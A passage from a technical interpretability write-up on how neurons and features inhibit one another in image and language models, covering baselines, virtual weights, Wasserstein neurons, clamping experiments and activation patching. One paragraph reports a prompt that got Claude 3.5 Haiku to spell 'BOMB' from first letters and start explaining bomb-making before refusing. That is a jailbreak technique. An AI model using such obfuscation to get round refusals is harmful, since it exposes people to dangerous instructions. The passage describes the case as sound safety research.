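| Attention head | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Earlier neuron | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Pre-activation | −1 | −3 | +2 |

The earlier neuron is the only inhibitor when we measure contributions relative to their values on ordinary text. If it had stayed at its usual value, the pre-activation would have been +1 and the activation 0.84. This comparison applies the working definition of inhibition, with a neuron's pre-activation as the target. The attention head looks like the strongest inhibitor when we measure from zero, but it also contributes −3 on ordinary text, so it acts as a threshold rather than a response to anything in this text.

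The baseline can also be a contrasting text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute how much one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to another. They score neurons by their change from a paired sentence, such as "The parent" for "The parents", or from zero if there is no pair. Using a pair cancels everything the two sentences share, including thresholds and any inhibitor that is equally active in both, so the choice of pair determines what kind of inhibition can be detected.

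### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that, in image models with ReLU, the images that give a unit its lowest pre-activation are a poor guide to what inhibits it. ReLU turns both −2 and −20 into zero, so lowering the pre-activation from −2 to −20 doesn't change the unit's output. A negative weight is useful where it cancels excitation that would otherwise have made the unit active. For example, a banana detector needs inhibition to stay silent on a duck's bill, but the image with the lowest pre-activation may contain nothing resembling a banana.

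People also learn little from these images. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a feature in the image classifier InceptionV1, then asked them to choose, from nine more images, one that also excited the feature and the one that inhibited it most. Participants could find the exciting image for features in early, middle and late layers. They were much better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer, where it is roughly an exciting image with its colours reversed, than in the deeper layers.

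Hamblin and colleagues used "maximally tense images", which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They estimated each contribution by multiplying an activation in the preceding layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to it. They then chose images for which the contributions were large in total magnitude but the feature's pre-activation was just below zero. When they checked the estimates on the outputs of several classifiers, the sum of the contributions from most layers tracked the true value almost perfectly, but this did not hold for contributions from individual pixels or in networks with batch normalisation.

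One example is a unit that detects curves of a particular orientation. Patches of uniform colour gave it almost no positive or negative contributions, so it was merely not driven. Some of the tense images had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. The unit would have been active without the inhibiting curve.

Large contributions of both signs can also appear when an image has nothing to do with the feature. One cause is superposition, the overlap between features' directions. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer units, an input also excited and inhibited other inputs' outputs. The inhibition was large enough to keep those outputs silent.

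This is still inhibition, because the wrong output would become active without it. But it corrects for overlap in how the network stores features, so it doesn't show that one input counts as evidence against another. The same may happen in full-sized networks. In InceptionV1's deeper layers, different features often had the same tense images, many showing one obvious thing, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause, but they know of no clean way to tell the two kinds of inhibition apart in a large network.

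### "Can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case in a language model comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The second network's units, called features, are not Claude's own neurons. Its largest version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

In a companion study, the team asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features are active by default because they receive input from features that are active on nearly any question a user asks the assistant. When the team asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were silent or weaker. Features for familiar people and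 for questions with known answers were active on that question, and they contributed negatively to the "can't answer" features.

The team then changed the features' activity directly. When they activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The most direct evidence comes from asking Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named a well-known paper by other people, and the known-answer features were weakly active. As the team turned them down, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually Claude declined to answer.

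Removing the supposed inhibitor reactivated the "can't answer" features, which is good evidence that they had been inhibited. It is weaker evidence of how much of the normal behaviour this circuit explains, because the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features, which also promote the "can't answer" features, wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

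The same team also studied features that seem to have been silent because nothing was driving them. A prompt got Claude to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words and begin explaining how to make one, before it stopped and refused. On the word "BOMB", features related to harmful requests were silent or weak. The team suspected that Claude had not yet connected the word with the request to make something. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times its later strength, the harmful-request features became active and Claude could refuse at once. This fits a missing drive but doesn't rule out inhibition, since a strong enough input will also activate an inhibited unit.

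An equally clear case of one neuron inhibiting another is hard to find. GPT-2's neuron 3594 comes close, but its target is an attention head. Arora and colleagues trace connections between neurons, but only among neurons that themselves contribute to the output. Their circuit for the capital of the state containing Dallas includes a neuron only if it accounts for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five leading tokens. A silent neuron adds almost nothing to that score, so it is left out however strongly it is inhibited.

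Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams leave out inactive features for a similar reason. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, and the same comparison would work for neurons. If the inhibition between features reflects what Claude does, Claude's own components must produce it, though possibly through many neurons that each contribute a little.

### Negative weights that inhibit nothing

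A neuron's most negative virtual weights aren't enough to identify its inhibitors, because whether an earlier neuron keeps it silent depends on the text. Suppose a neuron responds to French legal terms and has a large negative virtual weight from an earlier neuron that responds to loops in Python code. In Python code, nothing drives the legal neuron. Its pre-activation might be −4 with the Python neuron's contribution and −1 without it, so it would be silent even without that contribution.

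Random vectors are almost never at exact right angles, so nearly every pair of neurons has some virtual weight, and about half of these weights would be negative by chance. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games led to features with no clear connection to games.

They tried to filter out the irrelevant weights by how often two units are active together. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from source $i$ to target $j$, let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be an average over many texts. One of their scores is

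$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This filter made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But a source that always silences its target is never active together with it, so $a_i a_j$ is zero on every text and the score is zero, as it is for the Python and legal neurons. The filter therefore discards perfect inhibition along with irrelevant weights, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. To tell the two apart, we also need to know whether anything was driving the target when the source was active.

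### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured which virtual weights matter in a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. As in the work on Claude, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with learned features. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and logits. They define interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

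They score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's output probabilities would move if the weight were gone. For a virtual weight $w$ from a source with activation $a$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

A large weight can have tiny effectiveness if the token is never plausible when the source is active, because $p$ is then close to zero. Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means the loss rises, so the weight was improving predictions.

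Turner and colleagues' main example is the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the next token should be "E". The largest weight in the direct path from "IN" to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place.

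The pattern was similar across the model. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so effectiveness can't identify every harmful weight.

A large negative weight is therefore weak evidence of inhibition until someone has checked its effect on real text. But it would be wrong to dismiss such weights as noise, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average. These figures come from a one-layer model without normalisation, and the balance may differ in larger models. The "utions" example, at least, doesn't depend on the learned features, because it connects one token directly to another.

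The same model contains a good example of real inhibition. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in computer code, and weakly active on some other whitespace. Attention excites it about equally on both, but its direct connections from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative, so it needs much more excitation from attention to become active on them. It stays silent on most of these tokens even though attention is exciting it. These negative weights are also among the feature's most effective and helpful ones.

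The neuron's largest positive weights would have been misleading. They come from the token's position in the text, but attention adds another contribution from position that almost exactly cancels them, so the two together behave like a small constant. If a large positive contribution and a large negative one come from the same information and always change together, they may only reflect how we split the sum.

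### Removing the supposed inhibitor

The best way to tell inhibition from a missing drive is to remove the supposed inhibitor and see whether the silent neuron becomes active. Turner and colleagues build this into their effectiveness score for weights that lead to features. Let $f$ be the activation function, $z$ the pre-activation and $c$ the contribution under test. The effect of the contribution is

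$$\Delta = f(z) - f(z - c)$$

For a ReLU neuron with $z = -1$ and $c = -5$, removing the contribution gives a pre-activation of 4, so $\Delta = -4$ and the source was inhibiting the neuron. If $z = -6$, from a bias of −1 and the same contribution of −5, removing the contribution leaves −1, so the neuron stays silent and $\Delta = 0$.

Multiplying a contribution by the slope of the activation function is a quick way to estimate its effect, but it misses inhibition of silent neurons. ReLU's slope is zero for any silent neuron, so the estimated effect is always zero. With GELU, the estimate can have the wrong sign. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU's slope is about −0.08, so the estimated effect of a contribution of −5 is an increase of 0.4, when the contribution actually lowered the activation from 4.0 to −0.16.

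To test a neuron, we would choose texts where it is silent and the suspected source is unusually active. We would then set the source's contribution to its value on ordinary text, but only in the input to this neuron, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the attention head. Changing the source everywhere would also affect the components between it and the neuron, including any that may be driving the neuron.

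The source should not be pushed past its usual value, because this can activate a neuron that nothing is driving. Suppose the source has an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of −5, and the neuron's bias is −1. Setting the source to 0 gives the neuron an input of −1, so it correctly stays silent. Setting the source to −1 changes its contribution to +5 and raises the neuron's input to 4, which activates the neuron as though it had been released from inhibition. This objection applies to strong interventions like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku if they take a feature below zero.

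The pre-activation also has to rise above zero, because a smaller rise in a plain GELU neuron may only move it into the dip of the curve. For a gated neuron, the gate has to open.

Removing a single source of negative input often won't be enough to activate a silent neuron. If 50 neurons contribute −0.1 each, removing one of them raises the pre-activation only from −1 to −0.9. But removing every negative contribution can't show that the neuron was being pushed down, because this would make practically any neuron extremely active. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 contributions of 0.05 in size with random signs. The positive ones add up to about 250 and the negative ones to about −250, so the total typically lies within 5 or 10 of zero, and removing the negative ones would raise it to about 250. The group to remove should therefore be chosen by something other than the sign of its contributions,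 such as all the neurons that respond to familiar names, and removing it should increase the target's activation more than removing other groups of the same size does.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest using such removals to search for inhibition without a hypothesis, by looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. This search would also find the corrections for overlap that Hamblin and colleagues found in small networks, since removing those corrections also makes a unit active. The texts that activate the unit after the removal should help distinguish the two cases. If removing a source makes the neuron for French legal terms active on French contracts, the source was suppressing a relevant response. If the neuron becomes active on Python code, the source was probably cancelling an accidental overlap.

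## Whether negative activations carry information

When a neuron's pre-activation is negative, GELU and SiLU output a small negative value. This value can inhibit something only if later layers use it. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Kong and colleagues argue that models do use it, and that a small group of neurons uses it for grammar. They study the value that enters the nonlinearity, which in a gated neuron is the gate value. A negative gate value gives a positive activation if the up value is also negative.

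### Wasserstein neurons

The experiments concern Wasserstein neurons, a type that Sawmya and colleagues identified in 2025. To find them, Kong and colleagues run Wikipedia articles (the WikiText 2 test set) through a model and record each neuron's pre-activation on every token. They rescale each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measure their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to match the curve. A neuron whose pre-activations follow a bell curve scores about 0, and one whose pre-activation takes two values equally often scores about 0.54. In most of the experiments, the Wasserstein neurons are the 1% with the highest scores in each layer, or about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

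Neurons with odd distributions also tend to send similar inputs to very different values. Kong and colleagues measure this by taking random pairs of input vectors and dividing the distance between the neuron's two pre-activations by the distance between the inputs, after normalising both. They call the average ratio mapping difficulty. The top 1% of neurons by mapping difficulty and the top 1% by Wasserstein distance are largely the same. In Llama's layers, 67% to 83% of the neurons on at least one of these lists are on both. Choosing neurons by mapping difficulty instead of Wasserstein distance gave the same overall results.

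Neither part of this selection favours inhibition. Rescaling removes each neuron's mean, so the mean does not affect the score, and a distribution has the same score as its mirror image. The side on which a distribution departs from a bell curve is therefore informative. The departure is mostly on the negative side in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, and less so in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so training puts little pressure on how they are distributed. *Input differentiation via negative computation* (Kong, Ning and Shavit, 2025), the workshop paper that preceded this work, argued that Wasserstein neurons use negative pre-activations.

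In the Pythia models, these neurons stand out from the rest within the first 25,000 training steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Their average Wasserstein distance rises along with the model's accuracy on a grammar test. Because many things improve early in training, Kong and colleagues then used an intervention.

### Clamping only the negative side

Kong and colleagues clamp negative pre-activations to zero in the chosen neurons and leave everything else unchanged. In a gated neuron, this makes the activation zero whenever the gate value is negative, whatever the up value is. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B's perplexity doubled only at 5%.

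They compared this with two controls. One clamps the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other clamps the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, using enough of them to raise perplexity on WikiText 2 as much as clamping the Wasserstein neurons did. Matching the perplexity required clamping 40% of the neurons in each layer of Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The perplexity-matched control is more important, because a badly damaged model might fail a grammar test for reasons unrelated to grammar.

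Both grammar tests consist of pairs of sentences that differ minimally, one grammatical and one not. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers a wide range of constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs on three: subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words like "ever" that need a negative context. The table also gives the average score on eight other benchmarks, which cover science questions, reading comprehension and common sense:

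| Model | Test | Intact | Wasserstein neurons clamped (1%) | Matched control | Random control (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
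| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping 1% of neurons brings TSE close to guessing. Clamping 40 or 50 times as many ordinary neurons doesn't hurt it at all, and even raises it slightly. The other benchmarks show the reverse, with the matched control costing Llama more than ten points and the Wasserstein neurons about four. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, and it is stronger evidence than a drop in one score, because it rules out the possibility that one intervention is simply harsher than the other. (TruthfulQA is the exception in Llama. It fell further with the Wasserstein neurons clamped.)

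Qwen shows only half of this pattern. Its grammar scores fall further when the Wasserstein neurons are clamped, but by much less than in the other models, and its average on the other benchmarks falls about equally either way. Either Qwen spreads its grammar over more neurons or it relies less on their negative side, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Two more results connect the damage to syntax. Compared with the matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons made Llama's predictions worse mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and not on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. When Kong and colleagues clamped four layers of Llama at a time, the earliest layers mattered most. Clamping the first four alone raised the error on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points, and errors grew steadily as more groups of layers were clamped.

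### Two tokens, both below zero

One neuron's behavior suggests that differences among negative pre-activations might help separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and, for neuron 5176 in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B, examined the ten pairs whose pre-activations differed most relative to how similar their inputs were. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other.

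Other neurons in the same layer specialise in a similar way. One separates "and" from other tokens, another picks out numbers, and a third separates prepositions from determiners. In every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first, pairs with two negative values make up at least 30% of the most strongly separated pairs. They are most common in the second layer. Pairs with two positive values are comparatively rare.

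These distances exaggerate the differences that later layers receive, because Kong and colleagues measure them before GELU. No two negative pre-activations can give activations more than 0.17 apart, while pre-activations of 1 and 3 give activations more than 2 apart. Pre-activations of −0.75 and −3 come close to that limit, with activations of −0.17 and −0.004. Pre-activations of −3 and −8 are further apart, but their activations are −0.004 and practically zero. A plain neuron can therefore separate two tokens with negative pre-activations only weakly, unless its output vector is long or many neurons separate the same tokens. In a gated neuron, the up value can enlarge the difference.

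The order also reverses below −0.75, where the token with the more negative pre-activation gets the higher output. If most of a neuron's pre-activations were in this range, its output would, on average, fall as its pre-activation rose. Oh and colleagues found that this is unusual in the plain GELU models they trained, where the slope of the nonlinearity, averaged over text, was positive for nearly every neuron.

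Llama has fewer pairs with two negative values than Pythia, and its most strongly separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative value. Kong and colleagues found that clamping did more damage in Llama layers with more doubly negative pairs, but they acknowledge that clamping itself could produce this correlation. It sets both values in a doubly negative pair to zero, which erases the distinction between them, while a mixed pair keeps its positive value. A layer with more doubly negative pairs therefore loses more distinctions, whether or not these matter especially for grammar. Kong and colleagues treat the correlation as suggestive and base their conclusion on the clamping experiments and a further control in which they flipped signs.

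### Flipping the sign

Zeroing a negative value changes both its sign and its size. To separate the two, Kong and colleagues let the chosen neurons compute SiLU as usual and then reversed the sign of every negative result, so that −0.2 became 0.2. When they did this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, which was worse than zeroing the negative values or even the positive ones. Flipping keeps the size of each value, so it should also roughly preserve the overall size of the stream, which normalisation depends on. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information.

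Even if flipping the sign of negative activations does more damage than zeroing them, that doesn't show they carry information, because flipping moves each value twice as far. Zeroing −0.2 shifts it by 0.2, and flipping it shifts it by 0.4 in the same direction. If the negative values were constant and later layers had adapted to that constant, flipping would still do more damage than zeroing. The same would be true of a bias vector, which carries no information about the text.

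Flipping also leaves the distances between negative values unchanged. Tokens at −0.25 and −0.05 end up at 0.25 and 0.05, still 0.20 apart. If these values serve to keep similar tokens apart, flipping should do less harm than zeroing, which removes the separation, but it does far more. Later layers probably do rely on which token has the higher value, but the larger shift from flipping is a simpler explanation for at least part of the damage.

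Flipping did more damage than doubling the shift would suggest. For small changes to a trained model, loss tends to rise with the square of the change, so a shift twice as large should raise the loss about four times as much. Zeroing 2% of neurons at most about doubled perplexity, which adds 0.7 to the loss, while flipping added 5.9, more than eight times as much. However, the square rule fails for large changes, and language models can break down very suddenly. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes "sharp phase transitions" as more of a model's critical units are disabled. Masking three of them in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 9.98 to $6.25 \times 10^{21}$. The paper counts more than a billion "neurons" in a 72-billion-parameter model, so these are not just the MLP neurons meant here. A perplexity in the thousands shows that the model has broken, but it is weak evidence of what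 the altered values meant.

In a less dramatic but more useful control from the same set, Kong and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU on the positive side only, which had very little effect. For a positive gate value $z$, this raises the gate's output by $z - \mathrm{SiLU}(z)$. Zeroing raises the output by the same amount at $-z$, and the increase is never more than 0.28. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that any small displacement of Wasserstein neurons is harmful, but the evidence is weak. These neurons may have positive gate values on few tokens, so the shift may have happened rarely, and adding at most 0.28 to a larger positive value may have little effect on later layers.

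### Keeping the average and removing the differences

A better control would replace each negative value with that neuron's mean negative value. This would remove the differences between tokens but preserve the neuron's average contribution. In a gated neuron, the replacement should happen just after SiLU, with the up value still free to vary, because otherwise it would also remove the linear leak. Kong and colleagues don't report such a control, so what follows is analysis rather than a measured result.

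Suppose that, when a neuron's gate value is negative, SiLU returns −0.25 on 80% of tokens and −0.05 on the other 20%, which are all determiners. The mean is −0.21. Several interventions are possible:

| Treatment of the negative values | Other tokens | Determiners | Average | Determiners minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.21 | 0.20 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the sign | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
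| Replace with the mean | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Subtract the mean | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reflect about the mean | −0.17 | −0.37 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

Setting the values to zero removes both the average and the difference. In this example, 87% of the mean squared change comes from the average, so most of the damage could be unrelated to determiners. Replacing the values with their mean removes only the difference, and subtracting the mean removes only the average. If TSE fell to near 55% under the replacement and stayed near 84% under the subtraction, the information would be in how far below zero the gate goes. The opposite result would suggest that TSE depends on the average.

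Reflecting the activations about their mean is a fairer test than flipping their signs, because it reverses which tokens have higher values without changing the average. If reflection did as much damage as the original sign flip, the argument that later layers depend on the direction of the differences would be much stronger.

Even with the opposite result, these neurons could still carry information about grammar through their up values. With the gate output fixed at −0.21, a gated neuron still writes −0.21 times its up value, which varies with the text. Song and colleagues' work on skipping neurons offers some support for this. Llama-3.1-8B kept more of its accuracy when they preserved the constant part of the gate outputs. However, they skipped different neurons and didn't test grammar separately.

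The matched control weakens a pure baseline explanation. In Llama, clamping 40% of the neurons removes a very large number of leaks and leaves TSE intact, so grammar can't depend on leaks in general. The Wasserstein neurons' leaks in particular would have to matter for grammar, perhaps because they are larger or point in directions that later layers use for agreement. This could be true, since the neurons were chosen without regard to how much they write. But because these neurons also separate "for" from "the", it seems more likely that the differences between negative values account for at least part of the effect on grammar, though the published controls can't show how much.

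### A closed gate that promotes "again"

The "again" neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows how a negative gate value can be useful. Gerstner and Schütze class it as a depletion neuron because its up and output vectors have a cosine of −0.85. A slightly negative gate value reverses such a neuron's effect, so it adds to what it would otherwise remove. The neuron therefore reinforces "again" on a token like "once", where the residual stream already weakly promotes the word.

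On most tokens, the neuron subtracts "again" with its gate open, as if the stream contained evidence both for and against the word. Gerstner and Schütze think this may keep the model from predicting "again" in place of similar adverbs such as "meanwhile". From the weights alone, one would instead expect the gate to open when the stream points away from "again", and the neuron to deplete that direction by adding the word. Where the neuron does add "again" with its gate open, as on the word "door", Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the stream points away from "again" by accident, because an unrelated concept has a similar direction, and that the neuron corrects this.

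This matters when labeling many gated neurons at once. Gerstner and Schütze sort them into prediction and suppression neurons by guessing the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine of its gate and up vectors. They call this guess "not very trustworthy". Their rule classifies 187 of the 847 depletion neurons in OLMo-7B (not counting the conditional ones) as prediction neurons and none as suppression neurons. It also classifies the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, which is right for texts with "once" but wrong for about two thirds of all tokens.

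They base their account of the neuron on its weights and on example texts, without any ablation. An easy test would be to clamp only this neuron's negative gate values to zero and check whether "again" loses probability after tokens like "once". The neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer could confound the result. The effect may be small, since the neuron's activations are much weaker on such texts than on those where it subtracts "again".

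### Removing weak activations

A model can lose many small activations with little increase in loss, which is surprising if small negative values matter so much. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer sends a token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a doubling of perplexity from 6.50 after clamping the negative side of 2% of neurons would be a 37% rise in loss.

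The two results are compatible, because weak activations and negative gate values are different things. A gate value of −1 with an up value of −10 gives an activation of 2.7, which may well be among the strongest in its layer. The "John" neuron in Llama, which Shone and Dunlap describe, has strongly negative activations with its gate open, and these could also survive the removal of weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also choose which activations to remove separately for each token, while Kong and colleagues clamp the same neurons throughout a text and so repeatedly shift them in the same way. In each layer of Qwen3.6, the one expert that processes every token kept all of its neurons. If a model has neurons that handle grammar on every token, that expert would be a sensible place for them.

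An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Suppose the intact model has an average loss of 2 and the whole 2.9% increase falls on one token in 50. The loss on each of those tokens then rises by 2.9, which makes the correct token about 18 times less likely. A model writing a long calculation could easily go wrong at one of them, even though it predicts most tokens as well as before.

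Tigges and colleagues found that the cut had removed something reasoning needed, and that they could restore it with what they call double-negative activations. The name suggests neurons whose gate and up values are both negative, like the "again" neuron on "once". The minus signs cancel, so these activations are positive, but SiLU limits them to 0.28 times the size of the up value, and many would be too weak to survive a rule that keeps only the strongest. That would make them a good example of a negative gate value that matters, though a researcher who looked only for negative activations would miss them.

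It is also unclear how far the 92.2% figure applies to other models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token to hold the increase in loss at 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, so every token passes through the whole MLP. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. Even in Qwen3.6, the share is about 18% when the always-active expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

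Dense models therefore depend on more of their weak activity than the original figure suggests, and the three models in which Kong and colleagues tested grammar are all dense. inneratom-ai ranked activations by strength without separating them by sign, so the study can't show whether the weak activations that matter come from open or closed gates.

### Used, but for what?

Damage after clamping shows that a trained model uses its negative values, but not that it needed them to learn what it learned. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) makes the same point about large positive gate outputs. Suppressing them in small trained models raised the loss, by 0.12 to 0.96 in a model with 30 million parameters, depending on the method. Yet models trained from the start with a gate that has no such tail reached about the same loss as models with the tail, because training fits the network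 to its activation function. The same is probably true of negative values, since ReLU models like OPT learn grammar without passing any on. Kong and colleagues accept that such models must do this by another mechanism.

A model can use a neuron's negative activations even if they don't inhibit anything. Suppose a plain GELU neuron has an activation of −0.17 on "for" and −0.004 on "the", and its output vector raises the logit of "dog" by 2 per unit of activation. The logit is then 0.33 higher after "the" than after "for". If the neuron rests at −0.17, it promotes "dog" after "the". If it rests near zero, it inhibits "dog" after "for". With the output vector reversed, it would inhibit "dog" after "the" in the first case and promote it after "for" in the second. In all four cases, both activations are negative and carry the same information about which word came before. Clamping them to zero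 always erases that information, so the resulting damage can't be used to tell which case is the real one.

The grammar tests can't identify inhibition either, because they don't isolate the effect on a single word. A model that prefers "the keys to the cabinet are old" to "the keys to the cabinet is old" may have neurons that raise "are", neurons that lower "is", or both. Clamping would reduce accuracy whichever kind it disabled. Telling them apart requires measuring the effect on each word separately, with each neuron's resting value as the baseline.

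## How patching tests whether a neuron suppresses a particular output

Clamping a group of neurons can show that a model depends on them, but not how they affect any one word. Activation patching comes closer to showing this because it changes a single neuron by an amount that a real text produces, without changing the prompt. Most current work follows two guides. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the common variants experimentally, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains what each kind of result is evidence for. Most of their examples are attention heads or whole MLP layers, but the procedure for a neuron is the same.

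### Patching one neuron

Suppose we suspect that a neuron lowers token A on a certain kind of text. The test has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts of equal length that differ in one respect. On the "clean" prompt, the neuron should be far from its resting value, and on the "corrupted" prompt it should be close to it.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the neuron's activation at the token position of interest.
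3. Run the clean prompt again with the neuron's activation from the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again with the activation from the clean prompt, which they call denoising.
5. Compare A's logit in each patched run with its logit in the unpatched run on the same prompt.

The corrupted prompt determines which property the test is about. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", then "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, while an Italian translation tests for the language. If a neuron has the same activation on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, however strongly it suppresses A.

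The corrupted prompt also supplies the baseline, so comparing the saved activation with the neuron's usual one is useful. If a neuron that suppresses A responds more strongly on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, noising lowers A, making the neuron look as if it supports A.

Some earlier studies corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that this can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". One attention head in the first layer helps with this task, but it appeared to hurt performance when they added noise. This did not happen when they swapped one name for another instead. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, and recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

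### What inhibition predicts in each direction

Let $Y(p, q)$ be A's logit when the model reads prompt $p$ and the neuron takes its activation from prompt $q$, with $c$ for clean and $r$ for corrupted. If the neuron inhibits A, removing its response from the clean run should raise A, and inserting that response into the corrupted run should lower A:

$$Y(c,c) < Y(c,r), \qquad Y(r,c) < Y(r,r)$$

The first inequality is the working definition, with the resting value taken from the corrupted prompt. It tests whether A would be higher without the neuron's response. The second inequality tests whether the response is enough to lower A on a different text.

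For a neuron in the last layer, the second test adds little because, if we ignore the final normalisation, the neuron's response changes A by $(a_c - a_r)(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u)$ on either prompt. But a neuron in an earlier layer can also affect A through later neurons, which may respond on only one of the prompts.

For example, suppose a later ReLU neuron adds 1 to A per unit of activation, and the neuron we are testing lowers its pre-activation by 4 when it responds. Here are two possible situations:

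| Other inputs to the later neuron | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| +3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one | Pre-activation goes from −1 to 3, so A rises by 3 | Pre-activation goes from −1 to −5, so A stays the same |
| +3 on both, but a second suppressor subtracts 4 on the clean prompt | Pre-activation goes from −5 to −1, so A stays the same | Pre-activation goes from 3 to −1, so A falls by 3 |

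In the first row, nothing activates the later neuron on the corrupted prompt, so there is nothing to suppress and denoising misses the effect. In the second row, noising misses the effect because another neuron also keeps A low. Under the working definition, the tested neuron doesn't inhibit A on that clean prompt, since A would be just as low without it, but it clearly can. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such cases as AND and OR gates. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising.

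Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions measure different quantities. They call the gap between them the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \big[Y(c,c) - Y(c,r)\big] - \big[Y(r,c) - Y(r,r)\big]$$

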